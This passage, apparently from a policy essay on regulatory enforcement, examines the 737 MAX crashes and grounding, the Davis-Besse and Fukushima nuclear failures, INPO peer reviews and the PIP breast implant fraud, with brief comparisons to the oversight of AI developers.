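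The forecast also implied a rate of false MCAS activations. If one false activation in a hundred leads to a crash, 15 crashes imply 1,500 false activations, or about one in every 96 aircraft-years. The fleet flew roughly 110 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so the FAA's figures implied about one false activation in that period. At least one occurred, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crew could not recover. A single case cannot establish how often pilots fail, but this outcome would have been very unlikely if only 1% of false activations led to a crash.

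It is still unclear who in the FAA's leadership saw the forecast, and the agency refused to tell the House committee. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, said he knew the method but not the details of this analysis. In February 2019 he and other officials briefed two senior members of the committee and called the Lion Air crash a "one-off". FAA management later declined to discuss the MAX analysis with an independent committee that was reviewing the method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

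Officials do not seem to have broken any procedure by letting the MAX fly. In 2023 the inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the crashes were consistent with its overall process for assessing risk, HSToday reports. The Flight Safety Foundation (2023) adds that the agency had let its risk assessment guidance go out of date. The FAA could forecast 15 crashes and remain free to decide how to respond. Of the six links between a hazard and its correction, only a duty to act was missing. A rule could have created that duty, for example by requiring the FAA to ground an aircraft above a certain level of risk or publish its reasons for not doing so.

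Boeing had little reason to hurry. In November 2018 one of its officials told American Airlines pilots that the software fix would take perhaps six weeks. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes. In January 2019 it proposed that pilots learn about the revised MCAS only by reading about it, the lightest form of training. The FAA doubted this was enough but agreed to evaluate the proposal, and the two sides scheduled simulator tests for 13 March.

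### The grounding

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March, killing all 157 people on board. Within two days, aviation authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, because its review of safety data from airlines and pilots had found no systemic problem. The foreign authorities had no better data, but they treated two similar crashes of a new model as reason enough to stop flights, whereas the FAA wanted evidence that the causes were the same.

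That evidence came from Boeing. On the morning of 13 March the company showed FAA officials that the two aircraft had followed similar paths. It also told them that a part from the Ethiopian wreckage showed the wing flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the fleet at three o'clock that afternoon.

The grounding was still in force 18 months later, when the House committee published its report. Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before the aircraft could fly again, and both examined it much more closely. They found software faults unrelated to MCAS, one of which could also have made the stabiliser move on its own. They also found bundles of electrical wire that ran too close together in about a dozen places. Boeing asked to leave the wires as they were, but the FAA refused, and the company agreed to move them.

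The wiring dispute is some of the clearest evidence in the case that enforcement can improve safety. The danger was remote and the repair was a nuisance, so Boeing would probably have left the wires alone if given the choice. It is hard to tell how much of the extra scrutiny came from the grounding and how much from public attention after the two crashes, but public attention alone could not have forced Boeing to move the wires.

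The FAA's proposed fines were much smaller. In December 2019 and January 2020, it proposed penalties totaling $9.3 million, or about $30,000 per aircraft, because Boeing had allegedly fitted weakened parts to the wings of 311 aircraft. Boeing had an estimated 400 undelivered MAX aircraft at the time and badly needed permission to deliver them.

Even with the fleet grounded, the FAA's testing may not have been fully independent. A Senate Commerce Committee staff report, based partly on whistleblowers' accounts, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests should have replaced the old assumption about pilots with a measurement. The FAA could keep the MAX grounded indefinitely, but it needed reliable tests to decide when the plane could fly again.

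### Reform and the door plug

Several investigations followed, and the FAA (2020) lists the official ones. In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which reformed the FAA's certification system. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2021) pressed the agency to carry out the act without delay. The Senate Commerce Committee received quarterly progress briefings from the FAA but still asked the inspector general to check independently whether the agency was complying.

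In February 2021 the inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the inspector general thought much work remained. By June 2026 two recommendations were still open. One was to update the Changed Product Rule to cover new technology added to old designs, as MCAS was to the 737. The inspector general can find faults in the FAA and recommend fixes but, like an AI testing institute, cannot impose them.

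The next serious failure was in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely. Boeing had delivered it only about two months earlier (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024).

From 2021 to 2023, the FAA carried out more than the required minimum number of audits at Boeing's 737 and 787 factories and suppliers, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). But its policy required only 18 audits a year for Boeing and all its suppliers, with a deeper review every two years. The inspector general called this inadequate for such a large and complex manufacturer. The FAA had also failed to make sure that Boeing solved its problems with suppliers. As in the Gujarat inspection experiment,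 meeting a target for the number of inspections was a poor guide to how much good they did.

The inspector general's office made 16 more recommendations. It found that the FAA had still not shown how it would resolve allegations of undue pressure inside Boeing (Cornwell, *FAA's 'failing system' of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog*). Five years earlier, the joint panel had raised a similar concern about the engineers who acted for the FAA.

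The FAA had earlier declined to punish Boeing for a production fault that seemed clear-cut. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this, kept building aircraft that did not match the approved design, and hid the problem from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, asked the inspector general to examine why the FAA had refused to act. Failing to punish concealment teaches a company that it can safely withhold bad news.

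The FAA has since faced another hazard that it could not remove immediately. In 2023 smoke entered two MAX aircraft in flight because of a feature of the engines. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the inspector general found the agency had followed its policy but needed to assess the risk further. Flight simulators did not properly reproduce the problem. The inspector general also urged the FAA to monitor how long a permanent repair would take, since Boeing was still delivering aircraft that would need it. The danger may be much smaller than that of MCAS, but the FAA was again relying on pilots to manage it until a repair was available.

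### Why punishing every report would backfire

More punishment in aviation could discourage people from reporting safety problems that regulators might not otherwise learn about. A pilot who sets a switch wrongly and corrects it in time may be the only person who knows, and her report could reveal that the switch is badly placed. Confidential, largely non-punitive reporting is meant to obtain such information. The authority protects the reporter's identity and does not normally penalise honest mistakes.

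Suppose that pilots make 1,000 such mistakes a year and inspectors discover 20 of them. If the authority promises not to punish pilots who report their mistakes, and 400 do, it learns of about 420. If it fines every pilot who reports, the reports will stop, and it will learn of only 20 and collect few fines. In Becker's terms, a larger penalty lowers the probability of detection when detection depends on people reporting themselves.

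The protection for reporting should exclude deliberate violations, because otherwise a company could break a rule, report itself and escape the consequences. It also should not prevent the regulator from having the hazard fixed. The FAA, for example, can order a repair to every aircraft of a type without punishing the mechanic who reported the fault.

People inside Boeing knew much that would have helped the FAA. A senior manager at the 737 factory raised concerns in 2018 about mistakes by overworked staff, and many whistleblowers contacted the House committee after the crashes. Members of the joint panel recommended that Boeing's delegated engineers be able to speak openly to the FAA "without fear of punitive action". The threat to these engineers came from their employer, so a promise of leniency from the regulator would not have been enough.

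Boeing had repeatedly recorded the simulator result and was asking the FAA to approve the design. A confidential channel might have helped an individual engineer report the result, but a company that withholds a test from its regulator has not made an honest mistake. A duty to disclose such results, with a heavy penalty for hiding them, would encourage reporting rather than discourage it.

### What accident rates can prove

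Flying is very safe. In October 2019 the joint panel reported a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. U.S. airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. The panel believed FAA certification had played a major part in this record.

These figures show that aviation as a whole works well, including its aircraft, pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and regulators. They do not show how much of this is due to certification, let alone to the threat of punishment. Technology and training have also improved, and there is no similar airline industry without a regulator for comparison. Airlines have their own strong reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy aircraft, kill crews and drive away customers.

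The American record is also weak evidence that American pilots or airlines would have coped better with MCAS. Both MAX crashes happened abroad, but most MAX flying did too. American airlines operated only 74 of the 387 aircraft in service when the second one crashed. If each aircraft had been equally likely to crash, both crashes would have involved foreign airlines with a probability of about 65%.

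Accident rates are least useful for judging a new model. If each of the 387 MAX aircraft had made four flights a day, the fleet would have taken nearly five years to have one fatal crash at the worldwide average rate, so a dangerous model could fly for months without a crash. The FAA relied on the fleet's overall safety record when it declined to ground the MAX on 12 March 2019, although the aircraft had not flown long enough for that record to be much evidence of safety.

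## Nuclear power: Davis-Besse, Fukushima and the industry's peer reviews

Severe reactor accidents are much rarer than airliner crashes, so a regulator learns even less from counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant, and it can order a reactor to shut down. In 2001 it drafted such an order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, then let the plant run for about seven more weeks. After the reactor shut down, its owner found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid.

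### How the NRC oversees a plant

The NRC licenses each commercial reactor and the people who operate it. A reactor's licence lasts 40 years at first and is often renewed for another 20. It comes with detailed limits. For example, a plant that finds a leak in the reactor vessel must shut down within 36 hours.

Specialists from regional offices and headquarters support the resident inspectors, but even together they cannot check everything. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that a plant's owner typically writes several hundred reports a month about problems that need attention. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the equipment most important to safety.

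Since April 2000 the NRC has graded inspection findings by colour. Green means very little risk, and white, yellow and red mean progressively more. The grades largely fix the NRC's response in advance. A plant with only green results receives the standard inspections, a white finding brings an extra one, and a red finding brings a large team and sometimes an order, which can change, suspend or revoke the plant's licence. This system comes close to the duty to act that the FAA lacked after the Lion Air crash, but it depends on inspectors recognising a serious problem when they see one.

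The NRC rarely has to use its strongest power, which is to order an operating plant to shut down. In its first 28 years it did so only once, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, after discovering control room staff asleep on duty in 1987. That count understates the power's influence, because a company that expects an order may agree to shut down first.

### What the inspectors saw at Davis-Besse

The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor, known as the vessel head, was about six inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through it and held the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The cooling water contained boric acid, which also helps control the reaction. Water that escapes through a cracked nozzle usually turns to steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm, but acid that stays liquid can eat through as much as four inches of steel a year. The NRC had known since at least 1979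 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts.

The signs of a leak at Davis-Besse accumulated for years.

| Sign | Earlier level | Before the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of cooling water | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15–0.25 gallons a minute after a repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning acid from the air coolers | Seldom necessary | 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 |
| Filters on the radiation monitors | Replaced about once a month | Clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002 |

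The resident inspectors knew about all of these. But the limit for unexplained leaks was one gallon a minute, and the plant was well below it. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later estimated that the leak behind the hole was 0.025 gallons a minute. The licence forbade any leak from the vessel itself, but no one had traced the missing water to the vessel.

A FirstEnergy official said that during a refuelling shutdown in 2000 he had shown an inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that he would not have thought the rust significant and would have expected FirstEnergy to clean the head before restarting the plant. FirstEnergy recorded that it had cleaned the head, but it had not.

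These inspectors had better access than almost any evaluator in another industry, but they lacked knowledge of corrosion and a reliable way to pass what they saw to colleagues who understood it. The regional office had no senior engineer assigned to the plant for much of 1999 and 2000. It also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so the plant received fewer of the inspections that might have changed that view. The plant's grades stayed green until FirstEnergy found the hole. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, records that NRC management later acknowledged an "institutional failure" in the agency's work during the 2000 refuelling.

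FirstEnergy also had a financial reason not to inspect the vessel head closely. Workers could inspect it only through openings of five by seven inches, and the company had put off improving their access for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost. France, by contrast, made operators remove the insulation and examine the nozzles thoroughly at every refuelling. After cracks appeared, these repeated inspections became so expensive that the operators replaced the vessel heads.

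### The shutdown order

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can make a nozzle break off, letting high-pressure water escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, due to begin at the end of March 2002.

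NRC staff were not convinced. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five safety principles they were using, and they later doubted even that one. The other six reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracked nozzles and leaks. In November the staff sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant down by the end of December.

The NRC then told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing". The operator might have made a real difference, but the agency later learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the job to someone who already had other duties. The NRC accepted the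 offer within days.

Part of the NRC's reasoning rested on a calculation. It estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious loss of cooling water. For the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core, it used FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives

1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 per year.

The NRC put the added risk from seven more weeks of operation at about 1 in 200,000. It later disputed that it had relied on this figure, although the figure appears in its written explanation to FirstEnergy. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was so uncertain that its value was questionable. Even so, the estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepts.

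The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so its staff borrowed guidance on licence changes. They believed they needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown for a breach of the leak rule, but an inspector could get that proof only if the reactor was shut down. GAO called this a "Catch-22". The staff had drafted the order on the separate ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition, but the NRC had no clear standard for how much evidence that ground required.

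The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, went further, finding that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger and that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the delay. The commission rejected both findings. Its chairman, Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that an order would not have required absolute proof and that the expert staff had unanimously judged the extra weeks safe. He also pointed out that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. He conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's measures.

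Meserve has a point, since the staff could not have allowed for a hole no one had found. But a correct prediction about the nozzles was no reason to postpone an inspection, because inspections can also reveal faults no one has predicted. GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it was made.

The draft order did bring the shutdown forward. FirstEnergy had insisted on the end of March until it learned that the commissioners had the order. The NRC's later preliminary estimate was that the vessel head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after 16 February. Waiting until 31 March would have used up six weeks of that margin.

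### What FirstEnergy paid

The NRC had also based its decision on false information. FirstEnergy had sent the agency five letters arguing that past inspections were good enough. The company admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Prosecutors alleged that employees had claimed to inspect parts of the vessel head that they could not reach, and had sent photographs with misleading captions.

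The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, including $5 million for restarting the plant in 2000 without finding and stopping the leak (NRC, *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations*, 2005). The agency said it would have shut the plant immediately had it known of the leak. This is hard to reconcile with its conduct in 2001, when a company manager acknowledged that there was probably a leak and the NRC still wanted more proof.

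FirstEnergy's $28 million settlement with prosecutors came on top of the fine, and the company could not legally pass either cost on to customers, according to The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). A Justice Department official said the settlement reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC. In Becker's terms, a penalty equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to be caught.

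The repairs and the two-year shutdown cost about $640 million, 19 times the two penalties combined. The NRC would not let the plant restart until FirstEnergy had replaced the vessel head, corrected the programmes that had missed the corrosion and shown that its staff took safety more seriously. As with the 737 MAX, control over the return to service gave the regulator far more influence than its fines did, but the NRC used that control fully only after the damage was obvious.

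### The tsunami estimates for Fukushima Daiichi

Japan had been more cautious than the United States about cracked nozzles, replacing the vessel heads it considered most vulnerable before any cracks appeared, but it was less cautious about tsunamis. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, produced or received several estimates of tsunami heights far above the one it had designed for.

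| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height above sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Highest water level measured after the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2000 | Computer estimate, doubled to allow for error | 10 m (5 m before doubling) |
| 2002 | New method from Japan's civil engineering society | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Government seismologists' view of where large earthquakes could occur | Up to 15.7 m |
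| 2008 | Reconstruction of a tsunami in the year 869 | About 9 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | More than 15 m |

TEPCO explained after the accident that it had taken the original figure from historical records because no tsunami guideline existed when it designed the plant. The reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level, but a 6-metre wave would have stopped the seawater pumps that carried away the reactors' heat.

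The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew about this danger. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded pumps at a plant in India, it studied flooding with the power companies. In 2006 it warned them that losing the pumps could damage a reactor core and asked for specific measures but didn't order any. Tsunehisa Katsumata, then TEPCO's president, later testified that the warning never reached him and that management might have acted if it had, according to The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012).

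New guidelines in 2006 required power companies to reassess earthquake safety, including tsunamis. A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International shows that TEPCO's interim report of March 2008 left tsunamis for the final report. The company had not submitted the final report by March 2011. When its engineers calculated the 15.7-metre wave in 2008, management asked the civil engineering society to review the method instead of building defences. According to *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026), criminal investigations and trials later revealed that management had deferred tsunami measures.

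There was real uncertainty about how high a tsunami could reach. By its own account, TEPCO surveyed the coast for sand and mud left by the tsunami of 869 and found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. But that uncertainty was a weak reason to do nothing, because a large tsunami could disable six reactors. TEPCO could have protected the backup generators and electrical equipment from flooding while the research continued.

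NISA had little basis for requiring action because it had not set a standard. The only completed reassessment was one TEPCO did voluntarily in 2002, and NISA never reviewed it. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency, quoted in Greenpeace's *후쿠시마의 교훈* ("The lessons of Fukushima"), concluded that "an effective regulatory framework was not available" to protect plants from tsunamis.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission that held 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission called the relationship between NISA and TEPCO "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and depended on the power companies for much of its expertise. The commission also found that the authorities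 had asked power companies to help explain why their plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of electricity. TEPCO gave NISA its 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

It is less certain that an order would have prevented the meltdowns. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable to evacuees. The court reasoned that a seawall based on the tsunami estimate would probably have failed, because the real tsunami was larger and came from a wider range of directions. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight buildings could have been part of the remedy. An order in 2008 would also have left less than three years for the work.

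Some Japanese companies had protected their plants without being ordered to. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi but survived, largely because its owner had built it almost 15 metres above sea level. A company that takes a hazard seriously can make a plant safe voluntarily, but the people living near Fukushima Daiichi had no way to make TEPCO do the same. Japan abolished NISA in 2012, created a more independent regulator and required existing reactors to meet new standards before restarting.

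### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The strongest case for evaluation without direct state enforcement comes from the American nuclear industry. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs an American nuclear plant is a member, but INPO cannot fine a member or close a reactor.

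INPO's main tool is the peer review. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watching people work and comparing what they do with the industry's best practice. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak openly, but the chief executives learn how their rivals' plants performed. An executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face people whose own businesses could suffer if it has an accident.

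A bad review can cost a company money as well as embarrass it, even without any action by the government. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. It takes INPO's ratings into account when setting premiums.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that an accident at one plant would threaten all the others, which gave companies a reason to police one another. Rees thought INPO had greatly improved how plants operated, but he argued that its influence depended on the NRC, because companies knew that ignoring INPO could lead to tougher action from the NRC.

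Peach Bottom is his best evidence. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years before the NRC shut the plant down in 1987, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. In January 1988 INPO sent the company a severe assessment that blamed senior managers and rejected their recovery plan as inadequate. The president resigned and the chairman retired within months. INPO had explained the company's problems better than the NRC had. But the executives who had resisted its private criticism gave way only once the plant was closed and they needed permission to reopen it.

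One case cannot show that INPO would fail without a regulator. INPO had presumably persuaded other companies to make changes quietly, but its reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check its successes or its failures. INPO's teams visited Davis-Besse too, and the corrosion still went undiscovered for at least four years.

A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. INPO tracked this figure and pressed plants to reduce it, but its effect is hard to isolate. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and unplanned shutdowns cost companies money. Because every company joined INPO at about the same time, there are no similar plants outside it to use as a comparison.

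Japan offers a rough comparison. TEPCO belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which runs similar peer reviews internationally, but Japan's nuclear regulator was weak. The reviews did not lead TEPCO to raise its tsunami defences. This supports Rees's argument only weakly, because before 2011 the association's reviewers concentrated on how companies ran their plants and gave little attention to whether the designs could withstand natural disasters.

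### Compulsory insurance and capped liability

American nuclear operators also face financial consequences under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes how the act requires them to carry insurance and caps their liability at the maximum cover available to the industry. The operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With roughly 95 reactors, the total comes to about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether and how to compensate victims.

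The arrangement guarantees victims money that a bankrupt company could not pay. It does less to encourage care, because the company that causes an accident contributes no more per reactor than a company that did nothing wrong, and neither pays for harm above the cap. The full cost of a bad accident could be many times the cap. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima, including the clean-up and dismantling of the plant, at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. The cap creates the same problem as limited assets in Shavell's theory of liability, except that here the law sets the limit.

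The shared payments give companies a reason to care about one another's safety, and so to support INPO. An operator could also lose its own plant, which may be worth billions, and this gives it a stronger reason to be careful than capped liability does.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. The nuclear record gives this idea little support. American reactor owners did not adopt their standards in exchange for the cap, and they needed a licence with or without it.

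### The cost of licensing

Critics of the NRC argue that its licensing has made new reactors so slow and expensive to build that the country instead built more coal and gas plants, whose air pollution kills people every year. If so, a regulator could make each reactor safer while putting the public at greater risk. This is a serious objection. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for NRC approval. It applied at the end of 2016 and received final certification in 2023. Companies pay the NRC by the hour for these reviews, so the agency bears little of the cost of a slow one.

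The usual reply is that construction problems matter more. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up about seven years late, and their cost more than doubled to over $30 billion. The NRC took about four years to review the licence application, but most of the delay and extra cost came after it issued the licence. The builders began before they had finished the detailed design, parts arrived late or faulty, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt.

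A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules had helped make American reactors more expensive, but so had falling productivity on building sites and the growing cost of engineering and supervision. Regulation and construction problems are hard to separate, because some of that supervision exists to satisfy the regulator. But faster licensing alone would not have given Vogtle a finished design or a better contractor.

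In May 2025 President Trump sided with the critics and ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. His executive order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and required the agency to limit its review fees. It also required the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even small doses of radiation carry some risk, and to give weight to the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, which raised doubts about whether the agency could still refuse a reactor the White House wanted.

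A deadline may be a reasonable answer to slow reviews of new designs, particularly if the NRC can still reject a design. Construction cost is a weaker justification for the order's instructions on existing plants, which direct the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens in its system of inspections and graded findings. That system rated Davis-Besse green while acid was corroding its reactor vessel head. The order gives the NRC until November 2026 to finish the new rules. It may take years to see their effect on construction and much longer to see their effect on accidents.

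## Medical devices: the PIP breast implants and approval in the United States

In aviation and nuclear power, a government agency decides whether a product may enter service, even if it delegates much of the work. For most medical devices that carry a real risk, the European Union leaves that decision to private companies that the manufacturers choose and pay. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. In 2002 PIP began filling implants with an unapproved silicone gel. It sold them under TÜV Rheinland's certificate until French government inspectors visited its factory in 2010.

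### Certification, approval and clearance

A European manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation designated by a member state, before it can sell a medium-risk or high-risk device. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for design, purchasing, production and inspection. For the riskiest devices, it also examines the design. It can suspend or withdraw a certificate, but national authorities handle the wider policing of the market. They collect reports of injuries, inspect factories and order unsafe products off sale.

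In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both jobs. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) describes the FDA's two main routes to market, approval and clearance. Approval requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, which takes a clinical trial. Some people propose approval as a model for licensing frontier AI models. Clearance requires only that a device be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which laboratory tests are often enough to show.

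| | EU certification | US approval | US clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A notified body | The FDA | The FDA |
| What the manufacturer must show | A sound quality system and, for the riskiest devices, a sound design | Safety and effectiveness, from clinical evidence | Similarity to an earlier device |
| Example | Breast implants | Pacemakers | Powered wheelchairs |

The FDA clears far more devices than it approves. From 2008 to 2017, it cleared about 2,825 a year and approved about 31.

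### How PIP deceived its certifier

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP also had to submit the design of its silicone implants. PIP submitted it on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland issued a certificate 19 days later, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation. The design specified a medical gel from the American supplier Nusil, but PIP had already been using its own cheaper gel for more than a year.

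The certifier carried out 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. The certifier told PIP when its auditors were coming, and employees hid the unapproved gel before they arrived. PIP also removed its purchases of the gel from its database.

But PIP did not alter its records of Nusil purchases, and these were enough to expose the fraud. Purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel, although it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it.

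The French health products agency inspected PIP's factory on 16 and 17 March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased. It found that PIP had filled many implants with a gel other than the one in the certified design. The agency suspended sales, and PIP was in liquidation by the end of the month. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

PIP had sold nearly a million of these implants since 2001. About 30,000 women in France had them, and more than 18,000 had them removed, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in 2018. The health ministry had recommended removal as a precaution because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

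The government inspectors found in two days what the certifier had missed for more than seven years, but they knew about the ruptures, whereas the law did not provide for sending incident reports to notified bodies. TÜV Rheinland also argued in court that PIP's rupture rate had been about 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, roughly average for silicone implants, and rose only at the end of 2009. If that is right, the reports gave no warning for most of the fraud. Only an examination of the implants or the factory could then have uncovered it, and TÜV Rheinland was the company with regular access to the factory.

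### What a notified body had to look for

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. PIP was insolvent, so she could not recover the money from it. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland.

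The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But a notified body that had evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The table compares these duties with what each check would have found at PIP.

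| Check | When the law required it | What it would have found at PIP |
|---|---|---|
| Announced audit of the quality system | Periodically | Little, because staff hid the unapproved gel |
| Review of the design | Before certification | Nothing, because the design named the approved gel |
| Comparison of purchases with production | On evidence of a problem | No Nusil gel bought in a year when PIP made about 20,000 implants |
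| Unannounced visit | On evidence of a problem | Unapproved gel in the factory |
| Examination of finished implants | On evidence of a problem | Probably the wrong gel |

Unless it already had grounds for suspicion, TÜV Rheinland could therefore skip the checks that would have worked. NRC staff faced a similar Catch-22 over the leak at Davis-Besse.

The certifier had little commercial reason to do more than the law required. Extra checks cost money, and a manufacturer that disliked them could hire another notified body. Gujarat's pollution audits had the same problem. Surgeons and patients could not reward a more thorough certifier, because they saw the same CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU rules) whichever body had certified the product.

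French judges decided that TÜV Rheinland had grounds for suspicion. Its auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. In 2018 the Cour de cassation ruled that they should therefore have investigated further, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). In 2023 the court upheld an appeal court's finding that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. The appeal court also said that simply asking Nusil about its deliveries would have confirmed that the implants contained something other than Nusil's gel.

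TÜV Rheinland replied that this was much harder than it sounded, because PIP bought many raw materials for many products. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much the implants needed, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. The company argued that no one would do this unless they already suspected fraud. The argument has some merit, because an auditor who checks whether staff filled in a sample of purchase orders properly can easily miss that other orders were never placed. But a year without any purchase of a product's main ingredient is a large gap, and the auditors themselves said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of an audit.

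### Sixteen years to compensation

Medical Xpress' *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018) reports that TÜV Rheinland called the fraud "undetectable". The courts took a long time to settle whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2013 | A commercial court in Toulon finds the certifier liable |
| 2015 | An appeal court reverses the judgment |
| 2018 | The Cour de cassation overturns the reversal and sends the case to Paris |
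| February 2021 | The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence finds the certifier liable in two other cases |
| May 2021 | The Paris appeal court also finds it liable |
| May 2023 | The Cour de cassation confirms that it was at fault but sends questions of compensation to Lyon |
| January 2026 | The Toulon court orders the first final compensation |

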